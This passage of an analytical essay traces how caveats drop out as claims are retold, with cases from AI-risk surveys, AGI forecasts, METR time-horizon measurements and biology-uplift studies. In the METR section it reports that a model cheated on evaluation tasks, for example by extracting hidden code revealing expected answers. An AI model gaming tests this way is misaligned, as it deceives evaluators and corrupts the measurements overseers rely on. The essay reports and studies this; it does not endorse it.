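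This method can reveal selection and drift together, which is its main advantage over scoring pairs. Greenberg also obtained nine successful applications for research money from the US National Institutes of Health and found the same distortions in eight. Some applicants cited the supposed early appearance of amyloid as a reason to fund their work. Applicants wanted funding, so this could be advocacy pressure from the experts themselves. But the same distortions appeared in papers that weren't written to request anything, and some authors may never have heard of the unfavourable experiments, because no review mentioned them.

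When an author leaves out contrary evidence they know about, the omission is only weak evidence of a motive. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a published lecture, a researcher on children's language problems recalls citing three twin studies that pointed to a strong genetic influence. For a year or two, the researcher forgot a fourth study that pointed the other way, despite having worked with the people who wrote it. The researcher noticed the omission only when checking the literature for a review.

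Citation trails have gaps too. Researchers sometimes learn of a finding from a review but cite only the original experiment, which *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* calls an invisible triangular citation. If the hedge was lost in the review, the citation trail won't show it. Speeches and press releases often cite nothing. Greenberg also had to interpret each statement by hand. A colleague checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, but other readers might have classified some citations differently. Finally, he did not test whether the belief was true, and a claim that spreads through bad citation can still be right.

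### A protocol for one claim

These methods make up for each other's limitations, so a researcher can combine them to find out whether, and why, the certainty of a particular claim changed. The invented dam report shows what each step involves.

1. **Fix the claim.** Before reading the later versions, write down what the claim covers: a dam failure, within 30 years, if the owner makes no repairs. A text that calls the dam "unsafe" makes a different claim. The log should record it as a replacement, without a certainty score.

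2. **Log each version.** Copy the exact sentence with its date, author, audience and cited source, and note separately what happened to the range, the condition, the confidence rating and any dissent. Also log every document that could have included the claim and didn't. *Micropublications* proposes a standard data format that links a claim directly to its supporting evidence, which would let other researchers check and extend the log.

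3. **Score blind.** Remove names and dates, shuffle the order, and have people compare the versions in pairs. One claim may yield only five or six versions, too few for errors to average out. Given how little Belem's participants agreed, each pair needs many scorers, and the researcher should publish the spread of their answers. A language model can act as an additional judge if it sees both orders. Scorers should rate separately how dangerous each version makes the dam sound.

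4. **Record new evidence.** Someone who has not seen the scores should list what engineers learned between one version and the next, and judge how far it justifies a change. If an inspection found a second crack, a firmer warning may be correct.

5. **Code who asked for each change.** Review comments, tracked edits and minutes may show whether the request came from the owner, the ministry, a campaigner, an editor or the engineers. If someone used a language model, keep the instruction and the output. Where the record is silent, the code should be "unknown", since guessing from who benefited would assume the answer.

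Even with a complete log, the researcher needs a comparison. They can give the original passage to several copy-editors who have no stake in the dam, set the same word limit, and score the results in the same way. If these versions gain as much certainty as the published one did, shortening is enough to explain the change, even if the owner or a campaigner had asked for it.

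## Surveys and forecasts of AI risk

A widely repeated statistic is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. It goes back to a 2022 survey. The questionnaire, the results and the main retellings are all public, so anyone can follow the claim from one text to the next.

### What AI Impacts asked in 2022

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reported 738 responses, some partial, a response rate of 17%. AI Impacts warned participants in the questionnaire that many questions involved "substantial uncertainties" and asked for their "current best guesses".

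In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a fact-check for the site Warp News, Sundin counted the answers to each of the three questions about disaster.

- **The long-run question** told people to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". 559 people answered. The median for the worst outcome was 5%, but 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.
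- **The general question** asked how probable it was that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". 149 people answered, and the median was 5%.
- **The control question** asked about the same outcome, but only as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". 162 people answered, and the median was 10%.

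The last two medians are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so the median for the control question should have been no higher than the other. AI Impacts suggested that the gap could be due to chance, because different people answered each question, or that mentioning a specific cause could have made the disaster easier to imagine and so seem more likely.

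The "half" figure comes from the control question, which 81 of 162 respondents answered with 10% or more. With so few respondents, its margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

### From the talk to the headline

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded a campaign group called the Center for Humane Technology, spread the number in a 2023 talk, The AI Dilemma. According to The Singju Post's transcript, they told the audience that half of AI researchers put the odds of human extinction "from our inability to control AI" at one in ten or more. The number and roughly the wording come from the control question, but Harris and Raskin attributed the answer to AI researchers in general rather than to the survey's respondents. They also left out disempowerment, so anyone who feared that people would survive but permanently lose power was counted as fearing extinction.

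The talk also compared AI to an aeroplane, with the question of whether you would board if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. A passenger would take that as the risk on today's flight, but AI Impacts had set no time limit. Sundin also objected that nobody yet knew how to build the kind of AI in question, so, unlike the plane, it could not be inspected.

*The AI Dilemma* (Center for Humane Technology, 2023), the web page for the talk, repeated the claim on 24 March 2023. The same day, Harris and Raskin gave a different version in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), a New York Times essay they wrote with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The three wrote of "half of those surveyed" and kept the words about disempowerment, but they described a risk "from future A.I. systems", which was the subject of the general question,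 and gave it the 10% from the control question. They also wrote that "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had been asked, although only 162 people had answered the control question. AI Impacts had invited people because they had a paper at one of two conferences, regardless of their rank or employer.

A month later, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, compared AI to an incoming asteroid in a Time article, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. Tegmark (2023) wrote that half of AI researchers "give AI at least 10% chance of causing human extinction". If he took the figure from the control question, he applied it to extinction from AI by any route, for which the survey's median was 5%. He may instead have rounded up the 48% from the long-run question. In that case, he dropped the assumption that high-level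 machine intelligence will exist, and changed "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, to extinction alone.

In the last step, BroBible's report on the talk left the 10% probability out of its headline, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*. The headline sounds more alarming than the survey, but read literally it understates the result, because three-quarters of those who answered the long-run question gave an extremely bad outcome some chance above zero.

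| Text | Whose view | Chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, general question | 149 respondents | Median 5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI |
| Survey, control question | 162 respondents | Median 10% | The same, through loss of control |
| Center for Humane Technology | Half of AI researchers | 10% or more | Extinction through loss of control |
| Harari and colleagues | Half of "over 700" surveyed | 10% or more | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI |
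| Tegmark | Half of AI researchers | At least 10% | Extinction from AI |
| BroBible, headline | Half of AI researchers | None given | AI "could" cause extinction |

Harris, Raskin and Tegmark all openly wanted AI companies to slow down, so this is a case of advocacy pressure. Like Sagan, they wanted to warn people. They also had a choice of numbers, and the more alarming one spread. None of them mentioned that respondents had on average given a 24% chance to an extremely good outcome and 14% to an extremely bad one. Sundin remarked that a writer with the opposite aim could have announced that twice as many researchers expected a good outcome as a bad one.

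Still, the campaigners did not strip hedges consistently. The newspaper essay includes a qualification that the talk's web page lacks, although Harris and Raskin put their names to both. When they appeared on NBC, the presenter Lester Holt said that "nearly half" of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction", according to the transcript in *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That accurately describes the 48% figure, except that it omits the assumption about high-level machine intelligence.

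### Where the critics went wrong

Sundin's correction also contains an error. He divided the 162 answers to the control question by the 4,271 people AI Impacts had contacted and concluded that the question had a response rate of 4%. But AI Impacts had shown each extinction question only to a random group, to keep the survey short. If a pollster invites 1,000 people, 200 reply, and a random 50 of those 200 are shown a particular question and answer it, the response rate is 20%, not 5%. Asking only a random subset widens the margin of error but doesn't make the sample less representative.

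AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method by its lead researcher, Katja Grace, reports that in the 2023 survey, on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. So few people dropped out that worried researchers cannot have raised the median much by being more likely to finish.

The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", but AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers were probably more likely to respond. Grace therefore looked only at respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median estimate was also 5%. Researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely than others to respond and gave higher estimates, which would make the survey's result slightly too low. These results are good evidence that the respondents resembled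 the others AI Impacts had invited. Of the limitations that Harris and Tegmark left out, the difference between respondents and researchers probably mattered least, as long as "researchers" means people who publish at the main conferences.

Grace also argues that the wording of the question makes little difference. In 2023 AI Impacts used four versions, and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. These results support the statement that the typical researcher sees at least a 5% chance of something like extinction, but not the claim that half see at least 10%. If the median is 5%, half the answers are 5% or lower, so at most half can be 10% or higher. Readers therefore need to know which version of the question produced the figure.

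Other critics objected to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in 2023 because many questions came from a "doomer" perspective, he said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because nobody had specified how or when AI would kill everyone. Some researchers also suspected that AI Impacts' funders had influenced the framing, since several belong to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to human survival.

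Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction, and that her group had no trouble finding money and so no reason to please anyone. The pressure could have been subtler, but funders can't explain the drift toward confident claims, because AI Impacts published the lower median along with the higher one and pointed out the contradiction. On 8 March 2023, 16 days before the New York Times essay, AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) set out every respondent's answer to the long-run question, from the most worried to the least. The funders' possible influence matters more to whether the original guesses deserve much weight. The *FAQ* calls them "rough estimates" and recommends more dedicated analysis over acting on the exact numbers.

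### The 2023 and 2024 rounds

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 respondents. It hedges its main result with the phrase "Depending on how we asked" and reports that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The 38% came from the long-run question, and the higher figures came from three questions about extinction or disempowerment, one of which set a limit of a hundred years.

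IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reported the full range and the reason for it, but called the 5% median a "mean". A few very worried respondents raise a mean much more than a median. In the 2022 long-run question, the median was 5% and the mean was 14%.

The same article quotes the researchers as writing "greater than 10 percent", but the abstract of their journal paper uses "at least". The difference can matter because people tend to give round numbers. In the 2022 control question, 81 respondents gave 10% or more and 62 gave 20% or more. If the other 19 all answered exactly 10%, then 50% of the group saw at least a 10% chance, but only 38% saw a chance greater than 10%.

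AI Impacts collected the answers for the fourth round in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was 10%, compared with 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the extinction question, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

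By the end of 2024, about half the respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Tegmark's sentence was nearly right by then, though it left out disempowerment, but it was still not an accurate report of the 2022 survey.

The doubled median also looks more dramatic than it is. If everyone in a survey answers either 5% or 10%, the median is 5% when 49% choose the higher figure and 10% when 51% do. In 2023 the share giving 10% or more was already between 41% and 51%, depending on the version of the question, so a fairly small change in opinion could have doubled the median.

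Portfolio reported most of the survey's limitations. It explained that the question covered more than extinction, that the figures are guesses about something unprecedented, and that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less at these conferences than they used to. It also noted that the answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

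Chatbots now also spread the statistic. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered an AI Impacts question about extinction. Their answers centred on about 10%, but the paper cautions that they "are not independent judgments" and probably echo training data that includes published polls of experts. Someone who checks the survey's figure against three chatbots may therefore only be getting the survey's own results back, much as Greenberg's chains of citations led back to the same few experiments.

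### Retellings that reassure

Other writers understated AI researchers' concern. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority in the 2023 survey "thought there was a 5% chance" of an existential threat. That majority had given 5% or more, and many of them had given at least 10%.

Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a post on an anonymous site, went much further. Its source was a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers that included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Three per cent named existential risk. The headline implies that no other researchers worry about it, but a researcher who named misinformation may also see a 10% chance of extinction.

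In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people give estimates over several rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they gave 18 of 24 risks each a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* kept the definition and the business-as-usual condition but reported a single "10 per cent chance" that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

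That claim merges 18 estimates into one and drops the "more than". If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The risks surely overlap, because a cyberattack and a race between companies could be parts of the same disaster, so 85% is too high. But the combined chance can't be lower than the chance of the most likely single risk, which was above 10%.

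NDTV's article appeared after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Others in the field then published their own numbers, which *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects with their limits intact:

- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction at more than 10% within the next decade.
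- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%, with no date.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down.

A headline that ranked the three by percentage would compare answers to different questions. Williams's estimate is conditional, and he may think the overall risk is much lower if he expects regulation. Hubinger and Irving may not disagree, since one person could put the risk at 15% within ten years and 50% in the long run. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put Hubinger's number beside Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20% and Elon Musk's "as high as 20%", and its summary gave a time frame only for Hubinger's.

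Some coverage that month was more careful. A Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr relayed in Greek, said that nobody knows whether AI will kill us all. Its second-best answer was that AI probably won't, but that the odds are still worryingly high.

### When AGI might arrive, and the missing "if"

Forecasts of when AI will match people often depend on a condition as well. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, for estimates that it can check later. Suppose the median expert on such a panel sees an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can, will exist before 2100. Suppose also that the median arrival year, if AGI arrives by then, is 2050.

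It would be easy to shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050". But treat the two medians as the view of one forecaster. There is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and half of that chance falls by 2050, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

On these numbers, the forecaster thinks there is a less than 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, some time after 2050. Dropping the "if" makes the forecast date earlier and hides the 20% chance of no AGI before 2100.

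The 40% is only an approximation, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 60%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives this century, at 90%, 20% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives chances of 54%, 16% and 47.5% for AGI by 2050, and the median of those is 47.5%. To get the figure right, whoever runs the panel has to multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

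Forecasts of harm depend just as much on their conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 "if AI progress is rapid". Without that condition, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. For example, if rapid progress had a 30% chance and the risk without it were 5%, the overall risk would be 11%, less than half the conditional forecast.

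The form of a question can move a forecast date by decades. In 2023 Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a list of years and asked how likely high-level machine intelligence was by each. Those answers reached a 50% chance 34 years ahead. They gave other respondents probabilities and asked for the years, and those answers reached 50% at 17 years. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks made a bigger difference. In the 2024 round, the 50% date was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. An article that gives only the 2042 date quotes the survey correctly but omits the best reason to doubt that date.

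### A scenario with a year in its title

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI takes over its own development and soon far surpasses people. The authors said the story roughly followed the course of events they thought most likely, but their median dates for AGI were somewhat later than the story's, with Kokotajlo's at 2028.

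The most likely year and the median differ when a forecast has a long tail. Someone might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the other 45% over later years. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is 30%.

Many people nonetheless took the title as a prediction. Kokotajlo moved his median to around 2030 in late 2025, and the Guardian reported in January 2026 that he had delayed his timeline. Readers who thought he had forecast 2027 would have seen a delay of three years, when his median had moved by about two. His uncertainty was far larger than either shift. That month he gave a 10% chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive by 2027, and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2195. His co-author Eli Lifland's 10% and 90% dates were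 2028 and 2165.

The authors later revised their forecast towards the original year. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from their organisation, the AI Futures Project, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration in which AI keeps improving AI. AI systems had advanced quickly in the meantime, including on METR's time horizons, so the revision may be a fair response to evidence rather than drift. But "after all" encourages readers to remember 2027 as the authors' original forecast, and the title's only hedge is "looks like".

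## Measurements of dangerous AI capabilities

Forecasters who changed their AGI dates in 2026 often cited measurements of what AI systems could already do. A test score holds only for the tasks and conditions tested, though it seems to need fewer hedges than an opinion. People who repeat the score can omit those conditions as easily as they can omit a survey's.

### How METR computes a time horizon

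The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. It pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. Where nobody has succeeded or tried, a researcher estimates the time. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its passes and failures:

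p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and a β of 0.6. It should complete about 72% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 20-hour tasks, but its 80% horizon is only 29 minutes. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show a similar gap, with horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%.

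GPT-5's 50% success rate on tasks near its time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes is an average across tasks, not its chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the model always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From 4 hours 49 minutes to "five hours alone"

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Suppose someone shortens this to "AI can work alone for five hours". The rounding does no harm, but the sentence loses nearly everything else:

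| What METR estimated | What the short version implies |
|---|---|
| How long the task takes a person | How long the AI works |
| Success half the time | Dependable success |
| A range whose top is 11 times its bottom | A known figure |
| Software and similar technical tasks | Work in general |
| A person new to the project | An experienced employee |
| Clear instructions and automatic marking | Ordinary work for a boss or client |

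When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. At five times human speed, an agent would take about 58 minutes to do a task that takes a person 4 hours 49 minutes. The kind of task matters even more. METR's method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. At the same ratio, Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of three to seven minutes for using a computer by sight.

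Most, but not all, of these omissions make the model look more capable. The true horizon could be well above five hours, and an AI that does five hours' work in one hour is in some ways more impressive than one that takes five.

News reports have also equated the length of tasks AI can complete with how good it is. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, but the doubling was in task length. A METR researcher has warned that doubling task length does not double how much work a company can automate, because the AI's remaining failures may be harder to fix.

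Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

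### METR's notes on its own limits

One of the original paper's main authors complained in a January 2026 note for METR that many people overstated how precise the time horizons were and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support. He wrote that he had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. A METR researcher has also complained that the caveats get lost in publicity whatever the group does.

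The measure was running out of hard tasks. In January METR (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the models' results, which moved the estimate for Opus 4.5 to about 5 hours 20 minutes. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the larger set "nearly saturated".

In March a further note from METR described a mistake in the curve fitting. A mathematical penalty had made the curves too shallow, and removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The note also tried other reasonable choices:

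- **Easy tasks.** The formula expects a strong model to succeed almost every time at very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve and push its halfway point towards longer tasks. When METR's analyst pretended that Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had a better record and a worse score.
- **Public tasks.** Leaving out tasks that anyone can read online cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic, which makes the model, said it had not trained on them. The analyst suspected that a handful of tasks suited the model unusually well.
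- **Human times.** People differ greatly in how long they take, and the longest recorded times are probably too long. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though the analyst was very unsure of the size.

Most of these changes lower the estimate for the strongest models, but the revised estimates stay within the published interval. In March, a reader who had repeated "12 hours" without the interval would have to correct it, while one who had kept the interval would have little to change.

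A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), instead raised models' time horizons by 28 to 47% by counting people's failed attempts as evidence that a task was long. The time in which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more robust than any single model's horizon.

Even the trend is uncertain, because most of the longest tasks have only estimated human completion times. A consistent error in those estimates could distort how much progress appears to have sped up in 2025.

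### Who removed the caveats

Some critics blame METR itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of current AI, wrote *The latest AI scaling graph* with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. *The latest AI scaling graph* praised METR's technical paper for warning that its tasks might not represent other work, but said that METR's blog and tweets "dropped the careful qualifications" and went far beyond the evidence.

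Some reports of AI capability measurements keep their caveats. METR's blog post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) stated that AI agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work. It added that it was "unclear how this corresponds to real-world impact".

Marcus has a better case against the tweet. METR opened it by asking when AI would be able to carry out long projects independently, then said that the length of tasks AIs can do was doubling about every seven months. It left out the 50% success rate and didn't mention software, even though doing so would have added only one word.

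Marcus also objected to the measure itself. He argued that GPT-4 could score 30 seconds on one reasonable set of tasks and 20 minutes on another. METR's analysts partly agree, since they consider the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. A single horizon is therefore a poor guide to work in general, but comparing models on the same tasks can still show whether newer ones have improved at them.

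METR has since added some of the missing caveats alongside the chart. It explains in the page's FAQ that a time horizon is not how long an AI can act by itself. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Many people on Twitter panicked at the Mythos result. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the same tasks would still challenge the model if METR required 80% or 95%. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so horizons at higher success rates probably follow the same trend. But the two horizons are not independent, because METR calculates both from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. Their similar growth is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and METR has too few tasks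 to measure a 99% horizon.

### One model, three horizons

In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
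| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR's usual rule gives the first figure, but METR did not regard any of the three as robust. One campaigner could use the first figure to describe Sol's capability while another used a figure 24 times as high, and both could cite METR.

At least one news report kept the caveats. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gave the highest and lowest values and explained that a horizon does not measure how long a model runs. The disagreement between the figures was the news, which gave the journalist a reason to include it.

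METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying on other test results, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review the post and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone, and warned the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

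### What METR has published since October

In November 2026 METR released two further studies. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup.

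The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quoted the interval but opened with the less hedged claim that things were "already accelerating on the order of a 2x speedup". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI.) Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) kept the word "might" but attributed the whole factor of two to AI.

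METR attributed most, but not all, of the increase to AI. If AI accounts for 60% of the extra speed, progress without AI would be 1.4 times the old rate instead of twice. AI would therefore have made progress about 1.4 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.4).

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) was more exact, reporting that development was "very roughly" twice as fast, "mostly" because of AI. It also explained that readers could not judge the data. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who doubt a summary can normally check the full report for its limits, but here some of the material needed to judge those limits is secret.

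*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's capability update of 20 November. Anyone who cites only the first half of the title loses the hedge. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task, AI models designed new tests for AI. METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, but they rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at this work, whereas models from a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. A writer could cite only the first result to dismiss the models, or only the second to sound an alarm.

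OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that month, estimated that agents at the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share was 35%, up from 13%. Success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some types of code.

These results are well below what METR's horizons would suggest for office work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses them to argue that forecasts based on the METR chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He has good evidence against those forecasts, but his title claims more than his argument supports. He accepts that METR measured performance on a benchmark, and the chart can be accurate for those tasks yet mislead anyone who applies it to a job. The office figures are also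 estimates, and they cover different tasks, so the gap between them and METR's figures is not a valid conversion rate.

### Biology without a control group

METR can at least compare the results of the models it tests with human times, but the early evidence on whether chatbots could help people make biological weapons had no such human baseline.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice and colleagues, June 2023) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible pathogens and gave some general guidance. Soice and colleagues said this suggested that chatbots would make such pathogens widely accessible, even to people with little training.

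The exercise had no comparison group of students who spent the hour with only a search engine, so it is unclear whether the chatbots helped students find anything they could not have found without them. The exercise also tested only whether students could obtain information, and someone who has read about a laboratory procedure may be unable to carry it out.

That September the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper by Seger and colleagues. They argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release for anyone to download and modify, and they cited several works on biological risk. The pseudonymous critic 1a3orn traced each of those citations to its source, and most led back to the classroom exercise. 1a3orn thought the best of the others were statements by Anthropic about tests whose data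 outsiders could not see. As with Greenberg's muscle-disease papers, a long list of references rested on very few experiments.

1a3orn also removed a hedge by describing the policy paper as an argument for banning powerful open models. Seger and colleagues had written that the risks of releasing some of them "may" outweigh the benefits.

A second study in 2023, by Gopal and colleagues, had participants seek help from an open model with its safeguards removed. It had no search-engine group either. One of its authors, replying to 1a3orn, conceded that such a group would have made the study much more rigorous, and that the study did not show that existing open models significantly raised the risk. The author defended the study by saying that its main concern was future models, which would know more and make fewer mistakes.

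It is reasonable to worry about later models, but a forecast about them needs its own evidence. A policymaker who read only that researchers had demonstrated the danger would not know that the forecast was a separate claim.

### The trial with 153 novices

A much better test appeared in February 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models and the internet, while others had only the internet. Because participants were assigned at random, any consistent difference between the groups should come from the AI.

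Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole series, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial had too few successes to measure AI's effect on completion with any precision. By a standard approximation, the results are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be, or almost tripling it. Even if AI doubled the chance, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would miss the effect about 70% of the time. As with the rats on the lowest dose of dioxin, the lack of a significant difference does not show that there was no effect.

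Other results leaned slightly towards a benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They had not planned this analysis in advance, and the interval includes the possibility that AI made novices somewhat less likely to succeed. "AI helps novices make weapons" would therefore be as poor a summary as "AI poses no risk".

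The trial is evidence against the claim that AI in mid-2025 could quickly turn most beginners into competent virologists, because about 95% of the AI group failed to finish. It doesn't show what trained biologists could do with AI, or what novices could do with later models. Some risk would remain even if the AI had no effect on these participants, since five people completed the tasks without it.

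### When "cannot rule out" becomes "can"

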